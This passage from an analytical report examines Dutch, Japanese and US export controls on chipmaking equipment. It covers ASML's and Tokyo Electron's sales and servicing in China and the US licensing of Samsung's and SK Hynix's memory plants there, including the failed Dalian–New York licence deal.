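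*Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2025) covers inspection tools for 300-millimetre wafers that use one of several listed technologies and can find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller. *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the most advanced plants already look for defects below 10 nanometres. The threshold therefore covers more than just the very best tools. The order also covers some tools that measure overlay to within 0.5 nanometres, and software that corrects mask patterns for DUV machines by simulating how they will print. ASML makes products of all these kinds but again expected no additional impact.

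In November 2025 the EU took over part of the Dutch control list. According to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), the NXT:2000i and later scanners are now on the EU list, while the controls on the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i and on measuring and inspection tools remain national. The Netherlands can therefore no longer drop the licence requirement for the newer scanners on its own, but a Dutch minister could withdraw the national controls by order.

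### ASML's sales to China

Before the Dutch rule, China was a steady but minor market for ASML, accounting for about 12 percent of total sales in 2019, 17 percent in 2020 and 15 percent in 2021. The table gives two measures for later years because press reports often confuse them.

| Year | China's share of total sales | China's share of system sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | 14% |
| 2023 | 26% | 29% |
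| 2024 | 36% | 41% |
| 2025 | 27% | 33% |
| 2026 | about 20% (ASML's forecast) | 19% (first quarter only) |

China's share of ASML's system sales peaked after the first Dutch rule. It was 49 percent in the first half of 2024, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *ASML* (2026). By then ASML could no longer expect licences for the NXT:2000i and later models, so Chinese customers must have been buying mostly older immersion scanners and dry machines. In January 2024 ASML had estimated that the Dutch and American rules together would cost it only 10 to 15 percent of its Chinese sales.

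CSIS puts China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue at 27 percent, while Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China* and others put it at 33 percent. The lower figure most likely includes servicing and the higher one only machines, since those two measures differed by a similar amount in 2024.

The 20 percent forecast refers to total sales, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) in China's state-run *Global Times*. Comparing it with 33 percent therefore exaggerates the fall. The fall also doesn't prove that the controls have started to have an effect, because AI companies' demand for chips has raised ASML's sales elsewhere, which lowers China's share. IO+ puts the company's total Chinese sales at up to $9 billion, compared with roughly €9 billion (about $10 billion) in 2025, so the decline in money terms looks modest. Quarterly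 shares also fluctuate. China's share of system sales fell from 36 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026).

Chinese chipmakers spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, IO+ reports, and may now have more than 300. HardverFokusz.hu describes the machines as stockpiled, while IO+ describes them as running in Chinese plants. If the spending and the machine count refer to the same machines, the average price was about $43 million, around half that of an NXT:2050i, which would fit purchases of older models. The Dutch government can't recall any of them, so its remaining influence over them is through parts and software.

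### What ASML can still sell and service

Under these rules, ASML can sell China dry DUV machines, and the oldest immersion scanners if their overlay error is above 2.4 nanometres, without a Dutch licence. Newer dry machines remain uncontrolled and a licence requirement is not a ban, so HardverFokusz.hu overstates the restrictions when it claims that China can no longer buy practically any ASML system launched since 2013. Whether ASML can sell the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to China depends on the buyer. *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026) described ASML's exports of immersion machines to China as only partially restricted.

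The exporter applies to Dutch customs and names the recipient, the final user and the final destination. Customs can also ask for the contract and a statement of what the buyer will use the machine for. A company that is unsure of its chances can first file a trial application on a form from the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax and customs administration. The ministry weighs each case against Schreinemacher's three aims and may attach conditions, for instance to ensure that the machine reaches its stated destination and is used only as agreed. Neither the orders nor the ministry's announcements set a presumption of denial for China.

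The same orders cover servicing because they control a listed machine's specially designed parts and the software and technical know-how for using it. In September 2024 the foreign ministry confirmed that ASML needs a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for controlled machines it has already sold, according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says* (2024). The requirement applies even to scanners that Chinese customers bought before the rules existed.

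Suppose a Chinese plant bought an NXT:1980i in 2021 and its wafer stage breaks down. ASML needs a Dutch licence to send a replacement stage from the Netherlands, because the part is specially designed for the scanner. A software update for the scanner also needs a licence. A standard pump that fits many kinds of machine does not need one under these orders. The orders do not list an engineer's labour, so a repair visit appears not to need a licence unless the engineer brings controlled parts or passes on controlled know-how. Repairs with parts already in China are harder for the Dutch government to supervise, because the orders apply to exports from the Netherlands.

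Since April 2025 the Dutch government has also controlled exports of equipment that raises a restricted scanner's output by 1 percent or more. An NXT:1980i processes around 275 wafers an hour, so an upgrade that adds three wafers an hour is covered by the rule. This stops ASML from upgrading a customer's old machines without permission when it could not sell that customer new ones.

The ministry appears to grant service licences fairly freely, although public sources don't show how many applications it refuses. ASML was still maintaining advanced machines in Chinese plants in 2026, and IO+ cites estimates of $1 billion to $1.5 billion for its service revenue there. For the whole 2024 extension, the ministry expected nine applications at first and then about five a year. These numbers are a poor guide to the volume of trade because EU law allows licences that cover repeated deliveries.

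### The company and the government

The Dutch government justifies its controls on security grounds, arguing in its orders that chips made with these machines can contribute to advanced weapons and that it must therefore know who will use a machine and for what. It objects to Washington making that decision for it. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The current trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has lobbied in Washington against the MATCH Act on those grounds, though protecting ASML's business is plainly also a motive.

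ASML accepts restrictions on its most advanced technology and promises to comply with Dutch, EU and US law, but it objects to how far the restrictions go and the reasons for them. In September 2024 Fouquet argued that the US increasingly had economic reasons for its demands, and predicted that the Dutch government would push back. The government does not always want what ASML wants, however. It revoked a licence ASML was using, and it requires the company to apply for permission to maintain machines it has already sold.

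After almost every new Dutch export control, ASML has told investors that it expected no material effect. These statements may reassure investors, but they make the controls look mild and weaken any claim that the Netherlands has so far made a heavy commercial sacrifice.

### Whether limits speed up Chinese toolmaking

ASML's main public argument against further limits is that they would help its Chinese competitors. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of rival technology. This is plausible, because a plant that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its output on an unproven domestic scanner. Chinese toolmakers therefore get few orders and little feedback from production, but every Chinese chipmaker would need them if ASML had to leave the Chinese market.

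Fouquet's comments that month fit this account. ASML's chief executive dismissed the threat from Chinese lithography makers and said they lacked drive, Caixin reported. But his remarks also suggest that years of restrictions have not produced much of a rival. China has had no EUV machines since the 2019 decision and almost none of ASML's newer immersion scanners since the start of 2024, yet domestic machines still meet hardly any of the country's needs.

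There are signs that China's work on its own lithography machines is speeding up. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. In December Reuters described a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that former ASML engineers had helped to build. It produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips, and the government's target for doing so was 2028. The EUV project supports Dassen's argument, since China is trying to build a machine it can't buy.

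Still, Beijing wanted its own lithography industry long before the Dutch controls. It founded Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment in 2002, 17 years before the EUV decision. In December 2025, while ASML was still selling to China, Beijing began requiring chip plants to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. According to CSIS, Beijing then gave Samsung and SK Hynix one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines for their Chinese plants. The rule gives domestic toolmakers some of the guaranteed demand that Dassen warns about, even without a new American law, though the waivers suggest that they can't yet meet it.

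John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee and a sponsor of the MATCH Act, reaches the opposite conclusion to Dassen's. He argues that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out, whatever the Netherlands allows. If he is right, continued sales only help China make advanced chips in the meantime.

The evidence does not show that the existing limits have backfired. Dassen's argument is stronger against ending all sales and servicing, which would leave Chinese plants with almost no other supplier and might push engineers to take apart and copy the scanners they have. But a cutoff would also do the most damage to Chinese chipmakers while domestic machines are this scarce. Choosing between the existing limits and a cutoff means guessing how many years China needs to build a usable scanner, and ASML is not a neutral judge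 of that because it would lose sales under a cutoff.

### Agreement or pressure

US pressure best explains the EUV decision and the revoked licence. No American rule required the EUV decision, and the Dutch government had already approved the sales it stopped by revoking the licence. Washington imposed its own control on the older scanners, and the Dutch adopted it partly to regain their authority. Delayed agreement better describes the 2023 rule and the 2025 additions. In both cases, the Dutch government accepted the security argument, wrote the controls into its own law and gave ASML time to adjust.

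US pressure does not seem to fully explain the five steps, although the Dutch never restricted a machine before the United States had raised it. The Dutch government also made its controls harder to undo, which it would have had little reason to do if it were only giving in. Schreinemacher sought support from the European Commission and other member states from the start, and since November 2025 the most important DUV control has been part of EU law.

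ASML has complied with export controls. It stopped shipping when a licence expired or a government withdrew one, and its public statements mention no case in which it voluntarily held back a machine it was free to sell. Anyone who wants the company to restrict sales further therefore has to persuade the Dutch government, which could refuse licences for mid-range scanners and spare parts under existing rules.

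## Tokyo Electron and Japan's equipment controls

Unlike ASML, Tokyo Electron promised in 2019 to give up sales it was free to make, four years before Japan had comparable rules.

### The 2019 promise

Yamazaki (2019), in *Top Japanese chip gear firm to honor U.S. blacklist of Chinese firms*, quoted a senior Tokyo Electron executive as saying the company would not do business with Chinese customers that Applied Materials and Lam Research were barred from supplying. The executive wanted the US government and industry to see Tokyo Electron as "a fair company", and pointed to its American ties since the 1960s, when it began by importing US equipment.

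US law did not clearly require this promise. The Japanese executives did not cite the 25 percent de minimis threshold as their reason. Executives at other toolmakers said they were in close contact with the industry ministry, METI, but one had received no specific instructions. That executive expected "deep trouble" for Japanese firms that used the American ban to expand in China. So the promise was a choice to follow US policy rather than a response to a clear legal requirement, though fear of Washington was part of the motive.

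It probably cost Tokyo Electron little at the time, because few companies on the US blacklist ran chip plants. The obvious example of one that did was Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory maker. Huawei's chip arm did not normally buy chipmaking machines. China became Tokyo Electron's largest market that year, according to Asia Times.

It is harder to establish whether the company kept its word, because its accounts don't break down Chinese sales by customer. Even sales to SMIC would not clearly have broken the promise. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but American toolmakers could still get licences to sell it many older kinds of equipment. The company also services advanced Chinese plants, which its American rivals are not allowed to do, and that is hard to reconcile with the promise.

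### The July 2023 rule

Japan's controls followed its January 2023 understanding with the United States and the Netherlands. METI published a draft on 31 March 2023, issued the final rule on 23 May and brought it into force on 23 July, nine and a half months after the American rule and almost six weeks before the Dutch one.

The rule added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to the ten that already needed an export licence. Like the Dutch order, it is a ministerial measure that goes beyond the Wassenaar list and does not name China. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* stresses that it applies regardless of destination. Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* explains that METI offers a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, so the destination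 still matters a great deal in practice.

Exports to China generally need an individual licence for each shipment. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) describes an exception, the "specific bulk licence", which METI can grant for repeated exports to one customer with whom the exporter has a continuing relationship. A Chinese chipmaker that has bought from Tokyo Electron for years could therefore qualify, if METI agrees.

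METI's test for granting licences seems narrower than Washington's. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then industry minister, said shipments would continue if the buyer did not divert them to military use, and he expected only a limited impact on Japanese companies (quoted in *Japan introduces chip-making equipment export controls*, 2023). BIS wants to slow China's development of advanced AI as well as weapons. A plant that makes AI processors for commercial data centres would fail the American test but might pass the Japanese one, depending on how METI judges the risk of diversion.

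### Japan's list beside the American and Dutch lists

The Japanese and American lists are very similar for new etching, deposition and cleaning tools. Japan controls wet-etching machines that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon. Chipmakers need this selectivity for the newest transistors, which they build by stacking the two materials and then etching one of them away. Japan also controls certain machines that etch holes less than 100 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide, a shape that memory chips require. The US list has the same thresholds for both types of machine.

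Japan listed some of these tools before the United States did. The equipment BIS added to its control list in October 2022 consisted of deposition machines, and BIS relied on its controls on advanced plants to stop most other sales. It did not list the etching and cleaning tools until October 2023, three months after Japan's rule took effect.

| | Japan, July 2023 | United States, October 2023 | Netherlands, September 2023 |
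|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Dry and wet tools above set thresholds | Nearly identical thresholds | None |
| Deposition | 11 items, including tools for cobalt, tungsten and ruthenium | Nearly the same range | Several types |
| Cleaning | 3 items | The same three kinds | None |
| Immersion lithography | All machines | Overlay of 1.5 nm or less; up to 2.4 nm for certain plants | Overlay of 1.5 nm or less |
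| Unlisted tools for advanced plants | No general control | Licence required | No general control |

Japan's lithography rule matters to Nikon, ASML's only foreign rival in immersion scanners. Japan set no overlay threshold, so Nikon has needed a licence for every immersion machine since July 2023. ASML could sell its NXT:1980i without a Dutch licence for another 13 months. Japan's rule was therefore stricter than the Dutch one for immersion scanners, and it still is for the oldest machines.

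The last row shows the largest difference from the US. As a result, Tokyo Electron can generally ship an unlisted etcher to an advanced Chinese plant, while Lam Research would need a licence to do so.

Japan also left Tokyo Electron's strongest product mostly unrestricted. The company had nearly 90 percent of the world market for coaters and developers in 2019, but the 2023 rule covered these machines only if they were designed for EUV. China has no EUV machines from ASML, so this part of the rule cost Tokyo Electron almost nothing there, and Chinese plants could still buy the coaters they need for multiple patterning with DUV.

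### Changes since 2023

In September 2024 Japan added several more items to its export controls, including scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips and the technology for making the newest transistors, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan updates Listed Controlled Items to include sensitive items*. Japan also adjusted its equipment thresholds to keep "a level playing field" with other countries' controls.

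The next large addition took effect on 28 May 2025. Press reports counted 21 items, but Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan's 2025 Advanced Semiconductor Export Control Amendment and All-Destination Licensing*, could not match that number to the final text. The new entries include:

- etching and deposition tools beyond those of 2023, and annealing machines that heat a wafer above 1,000 degrees for less than two milliseconds
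- cleaning machines that dry wafers with supercritical carbon dioxide or by sublimation
- inspection tools for 300-millimetre wafers that find defects of about 21 nanometres or smaller
- some equipment used with or in DUV immersion lithography, which may take in some coaters
- imprint lithography machines, which press a pattern into the wafer instead of projecting it, if their overlay is 4 nanometres or better

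The inspection threshold matches the Dutch one but took effect almost two months later, and almost six months after the American rule. The imprint entry affects Canon, which does not sell immersion scanners but launched an imprint machine in 2023 as a cheaper way to make small features.

Japan also has a list of foreign organisations, the End User List, but it is much weaker than the American Entity List. METI's *Review of the End User List* (2025) describes it as reference information and "not an embargo list". Exporters selling to a listed buyer must apply for a licence unless it is evident that the goods will not help develop weapons of mass destruction or missiles. A toolmaker that can show this may sell the buyer a machine without a licence, provided the machine is not on Japan's list of controlled goods.

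METI's End User List grew by 42 organisations to 748 in February 2025. *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that it reached 835 in October and for the first time included organisations that raise concerns about conventional weapons. The same reform requires exporters to check the buyer and the end use when they send ordinary chips and inspection equipment to destinations such as China. These checks give METI more chances to catch a suspicious sale, but they still target military uses rather than advanced chipmaking.

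### Tokyo Electron's sales to China

The company's financial year ends in March, so the Japanese rule took effect about a third of the way through the second year in this table.

| Year to March | Sales to China | Total sales | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ¥527 billion | ¥2,209 billion | 24% |
| 2024 | ¥813 billion | ¥1,831 billion | 44% |
| 2025 | ¥1,015 billion | ¥2,432 billion | 42% |
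| 2026 | about ¥810 billion (estimate) | ¥2,444 billion | about 33% (estimate) |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Tokyo Electron's annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2025), and the 2023 figure for China comes from Statista's *Sales of Tokyo Electron Ltd. in fiscal year 2023, by region* (2023). The 2026 estimate is based on TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026), which cites Nikkei. Tokyo Electron, Screen Holdings and Kokusai Electric together sold nearly 20 percent less to China that year, and the table assumes that Tokyo Electron's sales there fell by 20 percent.

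China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales almost doubled, to 44 percent, in the year Japan's controls began. This was partly because sales to the rest of the world fell by about 40 percent as makers of memory, phones and computers cut back. If sales elsewhere had held steady, China's share would have risen to about 33 percent. Sales to China also grew by more than half, which the fall elsewhere does not explain.

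### Backfilling or ordinary demand

Most of the growth seems to have come from demand for older kinds of chips. The growth began before the rule took effect. DIGITIMES reported that China was the only region where Tokyo Electron's sales grew in the preceding quarter. The securities report credits Chinese investment in mature nodes, which Beijing encourages to make the country more self-sufficient. In Tokyo Electron's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, chief executive Toshiki Kawai estimated that China accounted for about 45 percent of world spending on wafer-making equipment in 2024, and that some 70 percent of this went on commodity logic chips. He also said Chinese customers had brought orders forward, so some of the sales may have been stockpiling.

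American toolmakers had the same boom in China. Lam Research earned 48 percent of its revenue there in the September quarter of 2023, and Applied Materials earned 45 percent in the quarter to January 2024. Their Chinese business should have shrunk if Tokyo Electron had mainly been taking over their customers. By early 2025, China's share of revenue had fallen to 34 percent at Tokyo Electron, 31 percent at Lam and 25 percent at Applied Materials, according to TrendForce (2025). Sales of coaters are also weak evidence of backfilling, since Tokyo Electron had hardly any American competition to replace in that market.

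When an analyst asked about competition in China, Kawai denied any intention "to capitalize on the regulations imposed by American Government" and saw no change in the company's position against American rivals. He had an interest in describing the company's intentions this way, and national totals can't confirm them. The House China committee reported in October 2025 that differences between the allies' rules had let non-American toolmakers sell to some Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply.

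Some backfilling is therefore likely, mainly at advanced plants that BIS has closed to American suppliers. If such a plant orders an etcher below Japan's thresholds, Tokyo Electron would be right to count the order as ordinary demand for an uncontrolled tool, and Lam would be right to see it as a customer lost to the US rules. Outsiders cannot tell how common this is without sales figures for individual plants.

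The recent fall in sales also has little to do with Japanese controls. Nikkei reported the first-ever drop in the top five Japanese toolmakers' combined sales to China, and linked it to the rise of Chinese competitors. Naura now mass-produces etchers for 28-nanometre chips, and another Chinese toolmaker, AMEC, is testing 14-nanometre tools at SMIC. Kawai said that local suppliers were gaining share in commodity equipment, where machines differ less.

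### What Tokyo Electron may still service

Tokyo Electron can service machines at advanced Chinese plants, including etching and deposition models whose new sales Japan now restricts. Its engineers calibrate the machines, replace worn parts and carry out preventive maintenance. American toolmakers cannot do this work because US rules cover their parts, their know-how and the help of American staff.

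Japanese law puts some limits on servicing. Nakagawa and colleagues explain that the 2023 rule also controls technology for using the listed machines, so Tokyo Electron may need a licence to send restricted technical data to a Chinese customer. A specific bulk licence can also cover such transfers. But a local engineer who fits an ordinary part from a warehouse in Shanghai exports nothing from Japan. Tokyo Electron's Shanghai subsidiary, which sells and maintains equipment, had 1,058 employees in March 2025.

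US law can still apply to some of the parts. Tokyo Electron has a factory in Minnesota, and anything made there is of US origin. The company would need an American licence to send it to an advanced Chinese plant, despite the exemption for equipment shipped from Japan.

Tokyo Electron earned ¥538 billion worldwide from parts, maintenance, upgrades and used machines in the year to March 2025, or 22 percent of its sales. The company does not publish the Chinese portion, but it would be about ¥225 billion if China's share of this revenue was the same as its share of total sales.

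A ban would hurt Chinese chipmakers, but estimates of how much vary. ChinaTalk cites experts who think the foreign machines covered by the US bill could all be inoperable within a year. It also notes that Tokyo Electron's local engineers could stay and repair the machines for another employer. Spare parts would be harder to replace than the engineers.

### Positions on closer alignment

Tokyo Electron has been more accommodating in public than ASML. Mark Dougherty, head of its American arm, told Reuters in October 2025 that more coordination between the US and Japanese governments would be welcome, and acknowledged that Washington had not yet achieved the outcome it wanted. His comments fit the company's wish, since at least 2019, to avoid appearing to profit from American restraint, though they were not an endorsement of a servicing ban.

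The company can also afford new limits better than it could in 2023. *TEL sees 90% profit surge as AI chip demand stays strong* (Chiang, 2026) reported in November that the company expected operating profit to grow by nearly 90 percent this financial year. Tokyo Electron also has its own reasons to be wary of Chinese toolmakers. In April the *Financial Times* reported that it had cut ties with a veteran executive, Jay Chen, over links to investment vehicles that backed Chinese competitors, though Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

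American supporters of the MATCH Act argue that Japan's rules leave a gap. The Vandenberg Coalition's advocacy paper *MATCH Act* (2026) says Japanese and Dutch companies "do not have the same restrictions" as American ones. The criticism is fair for servicing and unlisted tools, but much less so for new machines on the control lists, where Japan's thresholds are close to the American ones and sometimes stricter.

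The Japanese government does not seem to have answered the bill as openly as the Dutch, who called Washington's approach unacceptable. Its rulemaking is a better guide to its position. According to Hamamoto's survey, Japan has widened a reporting duty for technology transfers and changed its Russia controls since Congress took up the bill in April 2026. On 19 October it also proposed a new package of amendments, including a new definition of a controlled type of oscilloscope. None of the changes already in force adds chipmaking tools to the controls or restricts servicing in China.

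Tokyo has reason to be careful about going further. In September 2026 China began demanding deposits of up to 99.2 percent on imports of a Japanese chipmaking chemical, officially as an anti-dumping measure (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*).

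## Samsung and SK Hynix: plants in China and memory sales

Unlike ASML and Tokyo Electron, which sell machines to Chinese chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix use such machines in their own memory plants in China, which supply customers worldwide. Since October 2022 they have needed US permission to keep those plants running, which gives the US government leverage over them that it lacks over the toolmakers. They also sell memory to Chinese customers, and US law leaves more of those sales to their discretion.

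### The three plants

| Plant | Product | Share of the company's output |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND flash | about 40% of its NAND |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM | about 40% of its DRAM (2023 estimate) |
| SK Hynix, Dalian | NAND flash | about 20% of its NAND (2023 estimate) |

The Xi'an figure comes from Reuters' October 2026 reporting, as summarised in Kwon's *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* (2026). The SK Hynix figures are older industry estimates and may be out of date. Dalian matters more than its share suggests because it is the only plant making NAND for Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, which sells storage drives for data centres.

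SK Hynix agreed to buy the Dalian plant from Intel in 2020 as part of a $9 billion deal. It took control at the end of 2021, less than a year before the US controls on advanced Chinese plants, and completed the purchase in 2025. The plant still appears in US documents from that year as "Intel Semiconductor (Dalian)", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

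A memory plant needs a steady supply of parts because its machines wear out. In an etching machine, for example, plasma erodes the parts exposed to it, so engineers replace them regularly. Pumps and sensors also fail, and a fault in one type of machine can hold up the whole production line.

A memory plant also needs new machines, because memory is close to a commodity. Customers can often switch between Samsung's chips and a competitor's, so the maker with the lowest cost per bit has the advantage. NAND makers cut that cost by stacking more layers of memory cells on each wafer. The wafer then costs more to process, but the amount of data it holds rises faster. Once competitors have made the change, prices fall, and a plant still making the old generation can end up selling at a loss. To make taller stacks, which need deeper holes, a plant must buy better etchers and more deposition tools,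 many of them from Lam Research and Applied Materials.

### From a one-year letter to an annual licence

The October 2022 rule affected the plants almost at once. On 11 October Reuters reported that KLA was about to stop supplying customers in China, including SK Hynix's operations there. The next day SK Hynix announced that the Commerce Department had authorised it to receive equipment at its Chinese plants for one year without separate licences. Samsung received a similar authorisation. BIS published neither letter, so their exact terms are unknown.

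One year is a short time for chipmakers, which plan factories over a decade. Later that month an SK Hynix executive told investors that in an extreme case the company might sell its Chinese plants or move the equipment to Korea. In February 2023 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said Washington would probably cap the level that Korean firms could reach in China.

The next permission, in October 2023, contained no such cap. BIS expanded the two companies' validated end user (VEU) status, which lets an approved plant receive listed goods without a licence for each shipment. The Federal Register's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) cites earlier VEU notices going back to 2010 for Wuxi and 2013 for Xi'an. The expanded list of goods let Samsung bring into Xi'an every item under US export rules that it needed to develop or produce NAND, apart from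 EUV equipment and the parts, software and technology specially designed for it. SK Hynix received the same terms for DRAM in Wuxi. BIS also lifted the limits on help from American staff at the two plants.

The permission had no expiry date and no limit on the number of machines, wafers or layers. It also covered goods arriving from third countries, so Samsung could move a used American etcher from Korea to Xi'an. Its main restriction was on EUV, which mattered most in Wuxi because the newest DRAM uses EUV for some layers. Reuters had reported in 2021 that American objections threatened SK Hynix's plan to install an EUV machine there.

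The 2023 rule lists only SK Hynix's Wuxi address, though press reports often say it covered all of the company's Chinese plants. Dalian had a separate VEU entry under Intel's name, which the rule did not change.

On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would end all three entries. Its notice, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), set the end date as 31 December and gave only one reason, the decision of the interagency committee that runs the programme. The press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), called VEU status a "Biden-era loophole" and argued that no American-owned plant in China had the same privilege. From then on, BIS intended to license what the companies needed to operate their existing plants, but not "to expand capacity or upgrade technology".

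The complaint about unfair competition is a little odd in memory, because Micron, the main American rival, packages and tests chips in China but makes no wafers there. Among American companies, toolmakers had the most to lose from the change, since Samsung can buy many unlisted machines from Tokyo Electron without BIS's permission.

BIS expected the revocation to produce 1,000 extra licence applications a year. Washington avoided most of that paperwork by offering annual licences. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that US officials had proposed approving a year's supplies for each plant in advance, in exact quantities. Plants can forecast which spare parts they will need for routine maintenance, but not for unexpected breakdowns.

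The licences for 2026 became public on 30 December 2025, a day before VEU status ended (*US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, a Reuters report carried by Business Recorder, 2025). The licences allow certain equipment up to set quantities but exclude equipment for upgrading technology or expanding capacity, according to Nam (2026) in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*.

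In early November 2026, SK Hynix was still negotiating a 2027 licence for the equipment that keeps its Dalian plant running. This was separate from its request for more machines there. Judging by last year's timing, a decision could again come in the final days of December.

### Keeping a plant running, upgrading it and expanding it

BIS's policy depends on distinguishing between keeping a plant running, upgrading it and expanding it. Replacing a worn etcher with the same model keeps the plant running, converting a line to chips with more layers is an upgrade, and adding lines to process more wafers is an expansion. These definitions work well enough for a spare pump but badly for what Samsung and SK Hynix are doing now.

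Samsung is converting part of its Xi'an plant from chips with about 200 layers to its ninth-generation chips, which have 286. According to Reuters' sources, the project is called "Monami" internally and has targets of 5,000 wafers a month by December 2026 and 40,000 by December 2027. Industry estimates have put the plant's total capacity at more than 200,000 wafers a month, so the 2027 target would be less than a fifth of that.

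In its statement to Reuters, Samsung said the upgrade complied with US export rules and that it was neither expanding capacity nor building a new facility. If the company counts capacity in wafers, that may well be right. But customers buy storage, and by that measure output would rise:

286 / 200 = 1.43

Each converted wafer would hold up to 43 percent more data if the rest of the design stayed the same. Converting 40,000 of the plant's 200,000 wafers would raise its total storage output by about 9 percent without increasing the number of wafers.

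The conversion may also require extra machines just to keep monthly wafer output steady, because taller stacks take longer to deposit and etch. An inspector counting new etchers in Xi'an could not tell from the number alone whether Samsung was making up for slower processing or preparing to expand.

Going from 200 layers to 286 is an upgrade even if it adds no capacity, and BIS said it did not intend to license upgrades. Samsung's claim of compliance could still be true if BIS made an exception, or if Samsung is using machines it imported under VEU status or Japanese machines that need no American licence. Reuters could not establish how much of the necessary equipment Washington had approved.

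The limits on SK Hynix's Dalian plant are similarly loose. The plant makes 192-layer chips, and the company plans to move it to 240 layers or more. According to the sources in iFeng's *消息称三星、SK海力士升级中国工厂，生产更先进闪存芯片* (2026), SK Hynix has permission to make chips of up to 240 layers there and may ask to do research on chips of more than 300. Moving from 192 to 240 layers is also an upgrade, so the limit in practice seems to be a layer count agreed privately with each company, and the public statement of August 2025 is a poor guide to it.

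Both companies told Reuters that they were upgrading these plants in close consultation with Washington. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that they are also spending more on equipment for the plants through 2027. They are doing so with no guarantee of getting the licences.

Companies that take subsidies under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds chip plants in the United States, must limit what they build in China, and the Commerce Department's 2023 rule for them does define expansion. A company expands an advanced plant if it adds a cleanroom, production line or other physical space that raises the plant's wafer capacity by more than 5 percent. Under that definition, Samsung could convert its existing lines to 286 layers. But the rule governs subsidies, and BIS does not have to follow it when deciding on export licences.

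### The Dalian cleanroom and the New York plan

SK Hynix more directly tested the distinction between operating a plant and expanding it. In 2023 it finished a second building in Dalian, known as Mod B, but with the memory market in a slump, it installed only some of the machines. By 2026 NAND was scarce and expensive, and Solidigm wanted to fill the remaining space with American equipment.

In late August 2026, Solidigm's co-chief executive Richard Chin and other executives met Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to discuss a NAND plant in the United States, which the company could offer in return for the licences it wanted. The officials seemed excited, according to a source in *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Solidigm then had nearly ten more meetings with the Commerce Department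 and rewrote its licence applications several times with the department's help.

Reuters reported on 14 October that SK Hynix was making the American plant conditional on approval for the Dalian machines. According to Kwon (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 美 공장 건설 조건으로 中 장비 반입 허가 요구*, the company replied that it was installing equipment in Mod B in consultation with the US government and with its approval, and that it was "not pursuing" an expansion of capacity. Two weeks later Chen (2026), in *SK Hynix's Solidigm ties US$45B US NAND fab to Washington nod*, put the American investment at $45 billion, which would have paid for two plants in Marcy, New York. The total could eventually have reached $100 billion.

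SK Hynix bases its denial on the claim that filling Mod B adds no capacity because it built the cleanroom in 2023, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). That is hard to accept, since an empty cleanroom produces no chips and the people who described the plan to Reuters said its purpose was to increase production in Dalian and help pay for New York with the proceeds. Even the CHIPS Act definition, which is more favorable to the company, would probably count new production lines in Mod B as expansion. SK Hynix has a better argument on fairness, since it planned the building before Washington had any rule against filling it.

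Kessler did not accept the argument either. At a meeting in late October he repeated that the US did not want more American tools going to China to upgrade or expand plants. His department never formally refused the licence, though, and kept working with Solidigm on the drafts. The Treasury would also have had to waive restrictions on American investment in China, and it was waiting for the Commerce Department to decide.

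In early December, with the licences still not granted, Solidigm gave up the New York plan and ended its option to lease the land. A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment.

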